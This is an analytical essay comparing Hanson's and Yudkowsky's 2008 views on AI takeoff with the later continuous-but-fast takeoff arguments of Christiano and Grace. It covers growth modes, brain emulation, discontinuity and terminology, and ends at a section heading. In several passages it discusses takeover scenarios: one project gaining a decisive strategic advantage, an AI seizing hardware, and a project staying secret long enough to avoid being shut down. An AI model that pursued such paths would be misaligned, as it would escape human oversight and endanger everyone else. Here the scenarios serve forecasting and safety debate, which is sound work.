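# Continuous but fast AI takeoff: how later writers revised the gradualism of 2008

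## The 2008 debate and the time scales of its gradualists

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from being roughly as useful as a human worker to having abilities far beyond any human's. Writers disagree about how long it would last, whether it would start with a sudden jump or grow out of earlier progress, and whether it would happen in one laboratory or across the world economy. The answers affect how much warning governments would get and whether a single company or state could dominate everyone else.

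The best-known early argument over these questions took place in November and December 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and former computer researcher, expected advanced AI to come through many small improvements spread across the economy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, expected one system to start improving itself and far surpass the rest of the world. From 2018, Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI safety, Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, and others took up Hanson's expectation of continuous progress but thought the change could take only a few years. How far they departed from Hanson depends on which of his claims about timing they are compared with, because he said quite different things about different periods.

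The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Early on, Hanson wrote that he thought they both expected machine intelligence to have an almost unprecedented impact and to appear, more likely than not, within a century. They differed modestly about the route. Hanson thought brain emulation, the computer simulation of a particular person's brain, would probably come first, while Yudkowsky thought programmers would probably build AI directly. They disagreed much more about the chance that a single hand-coded system would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1 percent and read Yudkowsky as putting it above 10 percent. Two weeks later Yudkowsky stated his view more strongly, writing that he thought a fast, local increase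 in capability was likely at some point in the development of AI.

### What "local" and "fast" meant

The debaters called this kind of runaway growth "foom". Yudkowsky used the word to mean an AI far smarter than anything around it, able to produce within a short time technologies that would take humans decades. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. "Local" meant that the growth would happen inside one system or project, which would need little from anyone else. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics objected to "fast", whereas Hanson objected to "local". The remark is accurate, and describing the debate as fast against slow leaves out Hanson's objection.

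Yudkowsky argued that throughout history the process doing the improving has stayed nearly fixed while its products accumulated. Brains did not redesign the evolution that shaped them, and people have built modern science with the same brain anatomy as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its own design would remove the fixed part. He compared this with investment, where someone who earns a steady return and never reinvests it gets a straight line, y = m·t, while someone who reinvests gets dy/dt = m·y, whose solution is an exponential curve. He argued that the same change to an already exponential process should make it either peter out or explode, since a gentle middle course would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. An AI might also acquire a great deal of extra hardware at once, by renting or seizing computers, and transistors run more than a million times faster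 than neurons. Growth would stay local because AIs of different design would find it harder to exchange what they had learned than to learn it afresh. Yudkowsky declined to give growth rates and held that the argument supported only qualitative predictions. In his closing statement he wrote that it would still hold if the foom took two years rather than a week. When Hanson pointed out that two years might give the world time to notice the AI and destroy it, Yudkowsky answered that projects have kept secrets for that long before.

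### Jumps, speed and dates

Whether progress jumps, how long the transition lasts and when it starts are separate questions, but the two men often argued about them all at once. Suppose an AI system scores 100 on some measure of useful work at the start of January, and the score keeps doubling every month, as it already has for a while. By the end of December it is 409,600. The score never rises more than about 2.3 percent in a day, and anyone who had plotted the earlier months could have predicted the December figure. This progress is continuous, meaning close to what the earlier trend would predict, but it is also extremely fast. Now suppose instead that the score has been growing by 2 percent a year, and one morning a new design raises it from 100 to 122, as much as ten years of growth at the earlier rate. This is a discontinuity, an advance far above the earlier trend, even though the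 score is still only 122 and growth may slow to its old rate the next day. Neither example determines the arrival time, the calendar date at which AI reaches a given level, since either could begin in 2030 or in 2130.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, later classified takeoffs by duration alone. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months to years, and slow if it lasts decades to centuries. (Christiano's "slow takeoff" of 2018 is defined by how quickly world output doubles.) Yudkowsky's two-year foom and the transition Hanson expected, which would take a few years, are both moderate on Bostrom's scale, though Hanson was timing a change in the growth of the whole economy and Bostrom was timing the rise of machine intelligence from human level upwards. Duration therefore cannot have been the main disagreement between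 Yudkowsky and Hanson.

### Growth modes

Hanson's case starts from economic history. He set it out for engineers five months before the debate in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, which begins by explaining why growth is usually smooth. A tractor has thousands of parts, so even a spectacular gain in one part improves the tractor only slightly. Most improvements come a little at a time from the people who build and use things. The world economy has more interacting parts than anything else people have made, so it should improve most smoothly of all. It did grow smoothly between 1950 and 2003, when no single technology had much visible effect on total output despite all the technical change.

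Over much longer spans, however, Hanson saw a handful of long eras, which he called growth modes, separated by rare and abrupt switches. Within each era, the economy doubles at a roughly steady pace. Because output before farming is hard to define, he used population as a stand-in for the hunting era and the size of the largest animal brains for the time before humans.

| Growth mode | Doubling time in IEEE Spectrum | Doubling time in Hanson's growth-modes paper | Doublings so far |
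|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | not given | 34 million years | 16 |
| Hunting | about 250,000 years | 224,000 years | 9 |
| Farming | about 900 years | 909 years | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | 6.3 years | 10 |
| The next mode | a week to a month | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | none yet |

Hanson's growth-modes paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), is the statistical work behind the magazine article. The figures here come from its May 2000 revision. Hanson took 54 estimates of world output, reaching back two million years, and fitted three exponential curves to them. To join two curves x and y, he used the formula (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). When a is 1, the curves add. A large value of a gives a sharp switch to whichever curve is higher, and a value close to zero gives a long, slow blend. The best fit had a = 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and a = 0.094 for the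 change from farming to industry. Hanson explained the difference by suggesting that farmers and hunters competed for the same land, while industry and farming complemented each other.

The slow blend also explains why the table gives two figures for industry. In the fitted model, the industrial mode has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years, but the world is still partway through the change, so output actually doubles in about 15. Each mode in this model grew between about 150 and 240 times as fast as the one before it. If the next mode speeds up growth by a similar factor, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

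In the magazine, Hanson gave the range of doubling times as a week to a month, which does not quite follow from the numbers printed beside it. Dividing the 15-year doubling time he uses there by 60 to 250 gives three weeks to three months. Starting from 6.3 years instead gives about one to five and a half weeks, which is probably the source of his range. The discrepancy matters little for the debate, because even at the slowest of these rates the world economy would double four times a year.

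The pattern rests on very few cases. Yudkowsky objected that human brains or slower evolution produced every one of them, so extending the series to machine minds assumes that it would continue despite a change in the causes. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) he called the dispute over which past events count as similar "reference class tennis". Hanson had partly conceded the point during the debate, when he put the chance that the next transition would break the series at between a quarter and a half. The data are also poor, because economic historians infer early output from population, and the population figures before 10,000 B.C. are themselves rough guesses. A participant in the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had written a statistical paper on such data, thought them so bad that elaborate mathematics might offer no more insight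 than verbal argument. Hanson's table is a safer basis for concluding that growth has sped up by a factor of around a hundred more than once than for predicting that the next doubling time will be two weeks.

### Many tools and much content

Even if past growth was smooth with rare switches, one project might still cause the next switch and keep the gains. To argue against this, Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself, use each round of better tools to make the next, and emerge only when its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. Hanson asked what could persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

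Hanson thought the closest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart led a team devoted to this, and in 1968 he publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically more productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson argued that a good tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky found the comparison of a mouse with a self-improving AI flabbergasting. He had a point, since Engelbart's tools did not make their users any smarter, and most of the work still depended on the users' own intelligence.

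Hanson applied the same thought to AI itself by distinguishing architecture from content. Architecture meant the most important and least modular features of a system, and content meant its many small, separable ones. He suspected that AI would improve mostly by gathering content, in which case no sudden insight would put one project far ahead. His example was Cyc, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat had begun in the 1980s to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat had concluded from an earlier program that machines learn slowly mainly because they know so little. In a 2010 post, Hanson wrote that he thought minds were like cities, which work well because a great many details are right. Nobody expects a deep theory of cities that would let its discoverers build one vastly better than New York.

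Hanson also estimated how much growth the opposite view would require. To overtake the world, an AI that starts well below the power of one human would have to grow by something like twenty orders of magnitude, or over sixty doublings. Twenty deep insights, each doubling the AI's power and helping it just enough to find the next, would multiply its power by about a million, which he called nowhere near enough. Yudkowsky disputed this calculation. He imagined some years of work bringing the AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it had advanced nanotechnology, and the rest after that. On those numbers, the twenty insights would nearly suffice for the middle stage, so much of the disagreement is about how much an AI must achieve before it can obtain physical power.

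Hanson's argument was better than Cyc, his example of it. Yudkowsky said at the time that Cyc contained almost no real knowledge, and the broadly capable systems of the 2020s learned mostly from enormous bodies of text, not from facts that people typed in. Hanson had also dismissed as pure fantasy the idea that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, and that judgement has aged badly. But he had also written that AI builders would need some way to inherit large chunks of what humanity already knows, and a large body of human writing provides that inheritance.

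### Sharing and trade between projects

If content matters most, a project that can borrow it does better than one that must make all of it. Hanson expected projects to trade, copy and leak content. He listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor in any field pulls ahead of the others. The gap widens when a few design choices are crucial or when the first arrival can seize a resource. Leaks, shared standards and dependence on one another's inputs narrow it.

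Hanson (2008), in *Outside View of Singularity*, argued that those who start a new growth mode have gained less of an advantage each time. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely. Farmers and industrialists displaced theirs far less, and Britain, which began the Industrial Revolution, did not pull far ahead of the rest of Western Europe. He suggested that the advantage has shrunk partly because generations have grown longer relative to the economy's doubling time, so a head start covers fewer of them. People have also become better at sharing information, so an idea can spread without its inventors replacing everyone else, and regions that depend on one another cannot easily push one another aside. He noted that the argument about generations might fail for machines, which can reproduce quickly. He expected moderate inequality in the next transition.

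Yudkowsky replied that AI research in 2008 looked nothing like a trading economy. Programmers could obtain databases of examples, but nobody bought ready-made learned concepts and plugged them into a new program. Two AIs that learned about apples separately would in effect store what they learned in different languages. Hanson answered that new technologies usually begin with many incompatible designs and then settle on a standard. Steam cars and pneumatic mail, for example, once looked viable. He thought researchers neglect compatibility because they want to write papers, whereas companies with customers work hard at it.

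Sharing limits how far one AI project can get ahead of the others, but it does not keep the whole group slow. Hanson granted that if many developers shared standards and content, the AI sector as a whole might grow very quickly while no project zoomed ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky thought this left out the dangerous part. He wrote that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not outrun one another than that AIs taken together will not outrun humans. Hanson replied with an argument about institutions rather than speed. He said AIs would rely on property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and killing or robbing humans would endanger those rights.

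### Brain emulation as the likely route

Hanson worked out only one route to machine intelligence in detail, which was brain emulation. One would scan a brain finely enough to record the location and type of each part of each neuron, then run computer models of how each part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. If the scan and the models are good enough, the simulation behaves as the original person would. The method appealed to Hanson because it doesn't require a theory of intelligence, and he doubted that one was coming. In IEEE Spectrum he called it the best chance of advanced machine intelligence within a century.

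In the scenario Hanson gave in the debate, dozens of groups try to build an emulation once an attempt with a 1 percent chance of success costs less than a billion dollars. Most fail within a decade, and the others learn from their mistakes. Eventually one group produces an emulation that is sane and cooperative but far too expensive to sell. Large investments follow, and Hanson found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead of its rivals. The leading groups quickly cut the cost of running the simulation by several orders of magnitude, after which further savings become hard. Sales begin when an emulation costs much less than the wages of some profession, and regulators and customers take months or years to adjust. After that the economy settles into a faster rate of growth.

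Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, disputed that cheap emulations would lead to a competitive market. He argued that the first successful project could scan a few loyal experts and copy them into millions of workers who all start with identical aims. These workers would quickly improve their own design and would hold together better than any human cartel has. Hanson answered that firms would choose whom to scan based on sanity and earning power, and that copies would fall out with one another as twins and ideologues do. Shulman then asked whether any American or Chinese president who understood the situation would leave such a firm alone. Hanson's answer works for a commercial race but much less well for a state project, and he admitted that he could imagine a Stalin running one.

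Hanson argued that emulations could make the economy double in weeks because machines that do what people do would relieve the scarcest input, labor. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. The first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, but the first copy might cost millions and the millionth thousands or less. Firms could create workers as fast as they needed them, without twenty years of upbringing and school, and Hanson thought this alone could double or quadruple the growth rate. Computing costs had long been falling much faster than the economy grew, and the cost of a worker would now fall just as fast. A faster-growing economy would also spend more on improving computers, which would make them improve faster still.

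He illustrated the onset with a landscape. Each task in the economy is a point on land, higher where humans have a greater advantage over machines, and the sea level is the machines' ability. For a long time the water rises slowly and covers a few tasks a year. If much of the land is a wide plateau, one more small rise floods nearly all of it, even though the sea is still rising at the same pace. This is Hanson's clearest statement of how steady progress in machines can change the world very rapidly.

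### The long wait and the short transition

Hanson expected all this to happen well in the future. In November 2008 he estimated that emulation would take two to six decades, arriving between roughly 2028 and 2068. He accepted the opinion of most older researchers that success with AI written directly by programmers was many decades off. His growth modes gave more scattered dates. If industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming had, the next transition was already overdue, and if it lasted for as many as the growth of animal brains, the transition would come by about 2075. In the version of the growth-modes paper that he preferred, the candidate dates run from 1976 to 2120, depending on what one counts. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) used a different model, based on the supply of and demand for investment, and put the fast mode roughly a century and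 a half away unless some new technology brought it forward.

Hanson knew that his growth-modes model estimated dates less reliably than growth rates. To test the model, he refitted it using only the data up to 1900. The underlying doubling time for industry was nearly the same, 6.4 years instead of 6.3. But the refitted model put the arrival of the industrial mode at about 2060 instead of 2020, and it predicted that world output would grow 22-fold over the twentieth century, when it actually grew 37-fold.

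Hanson's longest estimates came after the debate, from asking researchers how far their fields had progressed. In August 2012, in *AI Progress Estimate*, he reported on a conference about reasoning under uncertainty, a branch of AI in which he had once worked. He judged that in twenty years the field had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human-level ability, with no noticeable acceleration, and the few veterans he asked there roughly agreed. At a constant rate, the rest would take another 180 to 380 years. Hanson said at least a century, and maybe a great many centuries. He kept asking specialists he met the same question. Their answers ranged from less than 1 percent in robotic grasping to 20 percent in language processing, though two experts on constraint problems said machines had matched or passed humans there twenty years before. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* found that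 most of the earlier answers were below 10 percent and that only one respondent reported acceleration. It also extrapolated to more than a century.

This was weak evidence even when it was new. It came from a dozen or so conversations, and the estimate assumes that progress stays constant. It also treats each subfield as advancing separately, so it cannot account for one method that improves many of them together. Three specialists who answered in 2015 and 2016 told Hanson that progress in their fields had sped up in the last few years. One of them worked on language, where machines have since advanced much faster than the estimate implied. The figure of a century or more described the conventional route at the pace of the time. It did not replace Hanson's forecast for emulation, which he had expected to succeed first.

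Hanson counts as a gradualist, but these long figures cover only part of his forecast, which was a long wait followed by very fast change. In June 2008 he wrote that the next transition "would take a few years at most", after which the economy would double every week to month. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum that if the transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. If it were more like the coming of agriculture, the change would be even more sudden. In an illustration in the growth-modes paper, the new mode first raises growth noticeably in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before. At the end of the debate he still told readers to watch for a transition, sometime in the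 next century, that would take several years and make growth two or three orders of magnitude faster.

Such a transition is continuous only in a qualified sense. Someone who in 2040 extrapolated the output of the previous century would be wildly wrong by 2047, and Hanson himself wrote that earlier growth modes had appeared with little warning. He was a gradualist in that he expected the transition to come from many small innovations by many parties, not from a single machine. But he expected a sharper break with the past in the world economy than almost any other economist did.

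Hanson also used different evidence to estimate when the transition would come and how fast it would go. He got his dates from counting doublings, trends in scanning and computer hardware, and the reports of discouraged researchers. He got his speeds from the ratio between one growth mode and the next, and from the economics of workers that a factory can copy. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum that his forecast of very rapid growth did not depend on how soon machines reached human ability or how quickly they became more intelligent. A reader who came to expect human-level AI in ten years instead of a hundred could therefore reject all his dates and still accept his account of what happens next.

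## What the 2018 essays kept from Hanson and what they rejected

Two writers took up the gradualist case again in February 2018. On 23 February, Katja Grace published AI Impacts' web page *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work people do. The next day, Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that AGI was more likely to come as a continuous acceleration across the economy or a large firm than as a breakthrough within a small group. Grace announced her page that same day in *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), where she remarked that Christiano had "basically the same idea at the same time". They shared only part of Hanson's case, and neither set out to defend him.

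### Grace's question and Christiano's forecast

Grace began by asking whether advanced AI would let a small group of people or AI systems take over the world. She found the debate disappointing because it had changed few minds and much of the evidence seemed to exist only in personal conversations. So she collected the reasons people gave for expecting a discontinuity near AGI and assessed each one. She thought a takeover was possible without a sudden jump, but less likely.

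AI Impacts first asked how often technologies leap ahead by more than about ten years' worth of earlier progress, and judged such leaps rare. Grace then considered eleven arguments that AGI would be an exception, and for nearly all of them noted what evidence would make the argument stronger. This order leaves the burden of proof with anyone who expects a jump. Yudkowsky objected to it in his first comments, which a colleague copied into the LessWrong discussion *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds* (2019). He found it hard to tell which of Grace's arguments drew a lesson from past technology and which just put AI in a familiar category and demanded heavy proof from the other side. He also said that her page greatly raised the level of the debate.

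Grace was more sure of some verdicts than others. One argument was that a finished AI is easy to copy, so a huge number of them could appear at once. AI Impacts thought this argument was confused, because the copies would replace slightly worse software that was also easy to copy. Another argument was that anyone with enough computing power to search for an AGI design could also train and run vast numbers of systems. Grace suspected that she had missed a stronger version of this one. She also had not investigated whether AlphaZero, a program that taught itself several board games, was a discontinuity. None of the arguments convinced her, but she considered the question still open. She wrote that she was "probably missing things", because many people who had thought about the subject gave a local takeoff a substantial probability.

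Christiano, by contrast, forecast that world output would double over some four-year interval before it first doubled within one year, an outcome he called slow takeoff. He gave the alternative, fast takeoff, about a 30 percent chance. He shared the essay on the AI Alignment Forum in a post titled *Arguments about fast takeoff*, where he wrote that he didn't feel he really understood the opposing view and suspected that his list was missing its core arguments. He had posted partly to draw those arguments out, and he added that different people seemed to believe in fast takeoff for wildly different reasons.

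Christiano's probabilities are much further from Hanson's than their shared reputation as gradualists suggests. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Scott Alexander wrote that the "gradualist torch" had passed from Hanson to Christiano, and admitted that he had only just learned how likely Christiano thought a fast takeoff was. Hanson had put the chance that one hand-coded system would suddenly leap to overwhelming power below 1 percent. In 2021, Christiano put the chance of the kind of world Yudkowsky imagined at perhaps 10 to 20 percent, about the same as his chance of no singularity at all. The two estimates are not for exactly the same event, but Christiano thought something close to what Hanson had dismissed was at least ten times as likely as Hanson did.

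### Weaker versions, wide effects and rare jumps

Christiano and Grace kept the idea that useful weaker systems come before powerful ones. Hanson had supported it with his account of how tools improve. Christiano reduced it to two premises, that a worse version of something is easier to build and that a worse AGI would have almost as much impact as a good one. He thought the history of technology supported this reasoning very well, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

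They also kept the claim that large jumps are rare, but supported it differently. Hanson had reasoned from the many parts in a tractor or an economy, whereas Grace looked for jumps in the records of past technologies. Her evidence covers simple technologies as well as complicated ones, so it would still be relevant if AI turned out to have few important parts.

Christiano agreed with Hanson that the effects would spread across the economy, but he explained this mainly by investment, whereas Hanson had stressed sharing between projects. He gave this explanation most clearly in an online chat about the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky kept returning to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had broken the earlier trend in computer Go. Christiano answered that such breaks happen when a large laboratory enters a field where individual programmers have set the standard. By the time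 AGI was near, he expected companies to be spending perhaps trillions of dollars on AI and its hardware, so a newcomer would find few easy gains left. Yudkowsky replied that heavy spending on a field often doesn't go to the work that produces the breakthrough, just as general spending on travel machines did not produce the Wright brothers' airplane.

Christiano's version allows for much more economic concentration than Hanson's. Christiano had said the acceleration might happen within a large firm, among other places, and in the chat he imagined Google and its peers growing to 10 to 20 percent of the American economy. AI could then affect nearly every industry while a handful of companies controlled it. Hanson had expected only moderate inequality, partly because he thought rivals would share what they knew. Christiano's argument from investment explains why a small newcomer would struggle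 to overtake the leading companies, but it gives much less reason to think those companies would share what they have.

Grace linked the rarity of jumps to the question of who ends up in control. AI Impacts thought that a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others, arguably requires a large discontinuity. A participant in *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds* objected that if progress around human level is steep enough, a project two months ahead might be able to overpower its rivals without any break in the curve. If ability doubles every month, for example, the leader is four times as capable as a project two months behind, and the outcome depends on whether a fourfold advantage is enough to win a conflict. The objection is sound, and Grace had already granted that a takeover without a jump was possible. Evidence that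 jumps are rare makes sudden domination less likely, but it cannot rule it out if growth is fast.

### The long wait and the brain scans

Neither Grace nor Christiano repeated Hanson's forecast of a long wait. They did not need a date, because the frequency of jumps and the usefulness of weaker systems do not depend directly on when AGI arrives. Christiano did expect a gap of years, rather than months or decades, between "merely very powerful" AI that raised growth to something like 50 percent a year and AI capable of 100 percent growth.

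This is close to Hanson's estimate that the transition itself would take a few years at most. Astral Codex Ten describes Hanson's AI revolution as gradual, taking decades or centuries, but that matches how long he expected the wait before the transition to be, not the length of the transition. Hanson's transition might even count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, because if the economy is doubling yearly within three years of first departing from normal growth, there is little time for a complete four-year doubling beforehand.

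The larger difference is that Hanson expected the economy to switch abruptly from one steady growth mode to another, while Christiano described AI as one more step in hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises as the economy grows, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Christiano therefore expected an eight-year doubling of output before the first two-year doubling, and a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling. He was more of a gradualist than Hanson, at least about the world economy.

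Christiano and Grace also left out brain emulation and wrote about AI that people design or train. Alexander remarked in 2022 that machine learning had advanced much faster than brain uploading, which made Hanson's position less relevant than it had been in 2008.

Dropping emulation probably strengthened the case for continuity. A simulation that gets most of a brain right may be useless to an employer, and in Hanson's own scenario most early attempts fail. He expected a smooth transition mainly because many groups would be close behind the leader and the cost of running an emulation would then fall. A modest chatbot or coding assistant can attract customers long before it can replace a person, so this kind of AI fits the claim about useful weaker versions better than emulation did. Hanson's main reason for expecting very fast growth still applies, since companies can copy trained AI workers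 too.

### Minds with a simple core

Christiano did not want his conclusion to depend on Hanson's view that minds, like cities, work well because of their many details. In the discussion under his post, he called Hanson a central example of someone who expects a slow takeoff, but wrote that Hanson's more detailed claims, such as that things are messy and have lots of parts, were irrelevant to this conclusion. He disagreed with many of these claims and thought they distracted from the strongest part of the argument.

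A reader in the same discussion summarized that strongest part, and Christiano accepted the summary. AI developers trade off qualities such as speed and generality to make their systems useful. The range of available trade-offs probably widens slowly and continuously, so a system that is suddenly better in every respect is unlikely. This argument works whether intelligence consists of a thousand separate skills or of one general method that gradually becomes cheaper to run.

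Christiano leaned towards a view quite unlike Hanson's. He suspected in 2018 that people could already build universal AIs, meaning systems that would keep learning on their own and reach any level of ability given enough time. He thought developers did not bother because such systems would be very slow and their universality would not help performance. His argument did not depend on this suspicion, and few found it persuasive. Members of a reading group that discussed the essay believed that most AI researchers would disagree with him. Yudkowsky wrote that he had no idea where the argument was heading.

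Grace considered whether one simple algorithm accounts for intelligence. AI Impacts listed some reasons to believe it does, such as how quickly evolution produced human intelligence, and the possibility that deep learning is already that algorithm and needs only more hardware and some adjustment. Hanson would have replied that minds are not simple. Grace instead argued that jumps have been rare even though society has invented many simple things.

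In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the essay came from the same "hostile universe" as Hanson's side of the 2008 debate. He held that AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 had refuted Hanson's hopes for smooth and domain-specific progress. GPT-3 could write stories, answer questions and translate after a single course of training, which is evidence against the idea that AI must gather its abilities piece by piece, but Christiano had already discarded that idea in 2018. Yudkowsky also complained that Hanson and Christiano treat smooth progress as the default and only defend it against exceptions. This complaint applies to Christiano as much as to Hanson, and to Grace as well. Christiano answered that Yudkowsky's view had predicted the years from 2015 to 2020 badly, and that he should name some bets in advance before claiming that events had proved him right.

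### The intelligence explosion

Christiano thought an intelligence explosion, the runaway improvement that occurs when AI improves AI, was very likely. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about how it would begin. In 2021, he described a point at which AI doubles the productivity of the whole field of AI research. The next doubling might take another six months and the one after that three, so the explosion would grow out of a period in which AI was already speeding up research.

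Hanson had also expected growth to feed on itself, but through the whole economy rather than inside one project. Christiano moved much closer to Yudkowsky by making AI research central to this process.

Grace did not make this move, which is an important difference between the two 2018 texts. Writing for AI Impacts, she noted that positive feedback loops are common and very rarely become fast or large enough to dominate the world, so anyone predicting an intelligence explosion needs a reason to think this loop is exceptional. She knew of no such reason but assumed that someone had probably proposed one. She added that an explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the one before, so her doubts about an explosion have little bearing on whether progress will be continuous.

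### What was left to argue about

In the discussion of Christiano's post, Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compared MIRI's disagreements with Hanson and Christiano. By his account, MIRI and Hanson disagreed about whether AGI would be a discrete piece of software that someone invents at a particular time and place. Christiano accepted enough of MIRI's picture that their disagreement was narrower, about whether a system nearly as good in every strategically important ability would exist before AGI. He thought neither disagreement was mainly about whether the change would take months or years.

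Bensinger also passed on an objection from Nate Soares, then MIRI's director. Soares said the main disagreement was about where improvement comes from, although people often took him to believe that an AI would make sudden leaps while it was learning. Existing systems might keep improving along their current curves, or someone might switch on a new system with a much steeper curve. Google's search engine, for instance, must have improved very steeply between not working and working a little. Soares thought a new AI system might similarly pass the whole of human knowledge in an afternoon. Grace replied that this was close to what she had meant all along. By a discontinuity she usually meant one system doing much better than the one before it, and a leap during training interested her only if it had that result.

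| | Hanson | Christiano | Grace | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker systems before powerful AI | Many useful tools | Nearly as much impact, years earlier | Usual for technology | Exist, but may change little |
| Where the change happens | Many trading firms | The wider economy or a large firm | One winner less likely without a jump | One project |
| Sudden jump | Below 1% for one hand-coded system | About 30% for fast takeoff | Unconvinced, but an open question | Likely |
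| Length of the transition | A few years at most | A few years | No estimate | Usually hours to weeks |
| Route | Brain emulation first | AI that people design or train | AI that people design or train | AI that people design or train |
| Nature of intelligence | Many separate parts | Conclusion does not depend on it | Conclusion does not depend on it | A core that generalizes widely |
| Intelligence explosion | Economy speeds up, not one project | Very likely, with a gradual start | Not persuaded | Likely, and inside one project |

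The table gives Hanson's views as of 2008 and Christiano's and Grace's as of 2018. Yudkowsky's column combines his statements from 2008 and 2021.

### "Slower takeoff means faster progress"

Christiano headed one part of his essay "Slower takeoff means faster progress". He meant that if overwhelmingly powerful AI arrives on a given date, a slower takeoff involves much more progress before that date. If such AI arrives in 2040 by a jump, AI in 2038 might still be one useful product among many, whereas if it arrives by steps, AI might already do a tenth of the world's work by 2038. Christiano wanted to correct the impression that he expected less from AI than his opponents did. He wrote that he imagined AGI arriving when "everything is already going crazy", while others imagined a world much like that of 2018 in which someone was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

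Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous because it assumes the final date is the same in both worlds. The date when superintelligence comes within reach depends partly on how ability grows with better designs and more computing power, which the two sides disagree about. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect AI's large effects to come later, counting from the present. Yudkowsky said the correct graph would show the slow curve starting to rise shortly before the fast one peaks, then climbing gradually to a later peak. In the example, the world with the jump might get powerful AI in 2034 and be far ahead by 2038.

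Yudkowsky was right about what the two camps predicted. Christiano's heading is true if the final date is the same, and it is a useful correction for anyone who thinks a slow takeoff means that little happens before the end. But someone who believes in a slow takeoff need not expect AI to affect the world sooner. Christiano later agreed that the time remaining and the speed of the takeoff are connected. Asked in 2021 about a world with only ten years left, he said he would expect a very fast takeoff, perhaps about a year, with no time for big, broad effects.

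The LessWrong writer Raemon (2024) offered an argument in Christiano's favor in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, weakly expecting that a smooth takeoff would on average also reach its end sooner than a sudden one. If progress is smooth, developers use AI to speed up AI research throughout, whereas before a sudden jump they make little serious use of it until near the end. This is plausible, but a sudden takeoff may still finish sooner if the jump lets someone skip years of intermediate work.

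### Why "slow" misled readers

Christiano's readers had trouble with the word "slow" from the beginning. One said that talk of a slow takeoff usually came with a vague suggestion that ordinary institutions would cope, so nobody needed to worry. Another said it called to mind science fiction in which robots as capable as people have been around for decades or centuries, giving society plenty of time to adapt. But Christiano had written that the process would take only a few years and that people could easily fail to handle it unless they prepared. His usage also conflicted with that of Nick Bostrom, who had earlier used "slow" to mean decades to centuries.

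*Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, which includes a reading group's notes, criticizes Christiano's definition of a fast takeoff for combining speed in calendar time, smoothness around human level, and whether the change happens in one place. Raemon had long confused the speed of takeoff with the arrival time of AI, an easy mistake because Christiano happened to expect both a smooth takeoff and a fairly long wait. Raemon feared that policymakers would make the same mistake and plan for more time than they had.

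Other writers changed the terms. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, a later LessWrong essay, describes a switch from asking whether progress would be fast or slow to asking whether it would be continuous or discontinuous. Tom Davidson, who built an economic model of takeoff, thought "slow takeoff" was a misnomer, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He expected AI to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years. A textbook from CeSIA, a French center for AI safety, treats speed and continuity as separate properties and cautions that Christiano's slow takeoff is by no means slow.

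Raemon preferred "smooth" and "sharp", or the older "soft" and "hard". He did not object to "continuous" but doubted that people would keep using a word with so many syllables. He had first proposed "smooth" and "sharp" in the discussion of Christiano's 2018 post, and was annoyed that people still said "slow" years later. One reader replied that "fast" made sense to her as a description of how steep the curve is.

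"Continuous" is clearer than "slow" because it does not imply a long wait or slow growth, but anyone who uses it has to say which quantity is continuous. Yudkowsky pointed out that some part of almost any process looks continuous to someone who examines it closely enough, even when the process has sudden effects on the world. For example, the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction was almost able to do so an hour earlier.

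## The argument from weaker precursors and the replies to it

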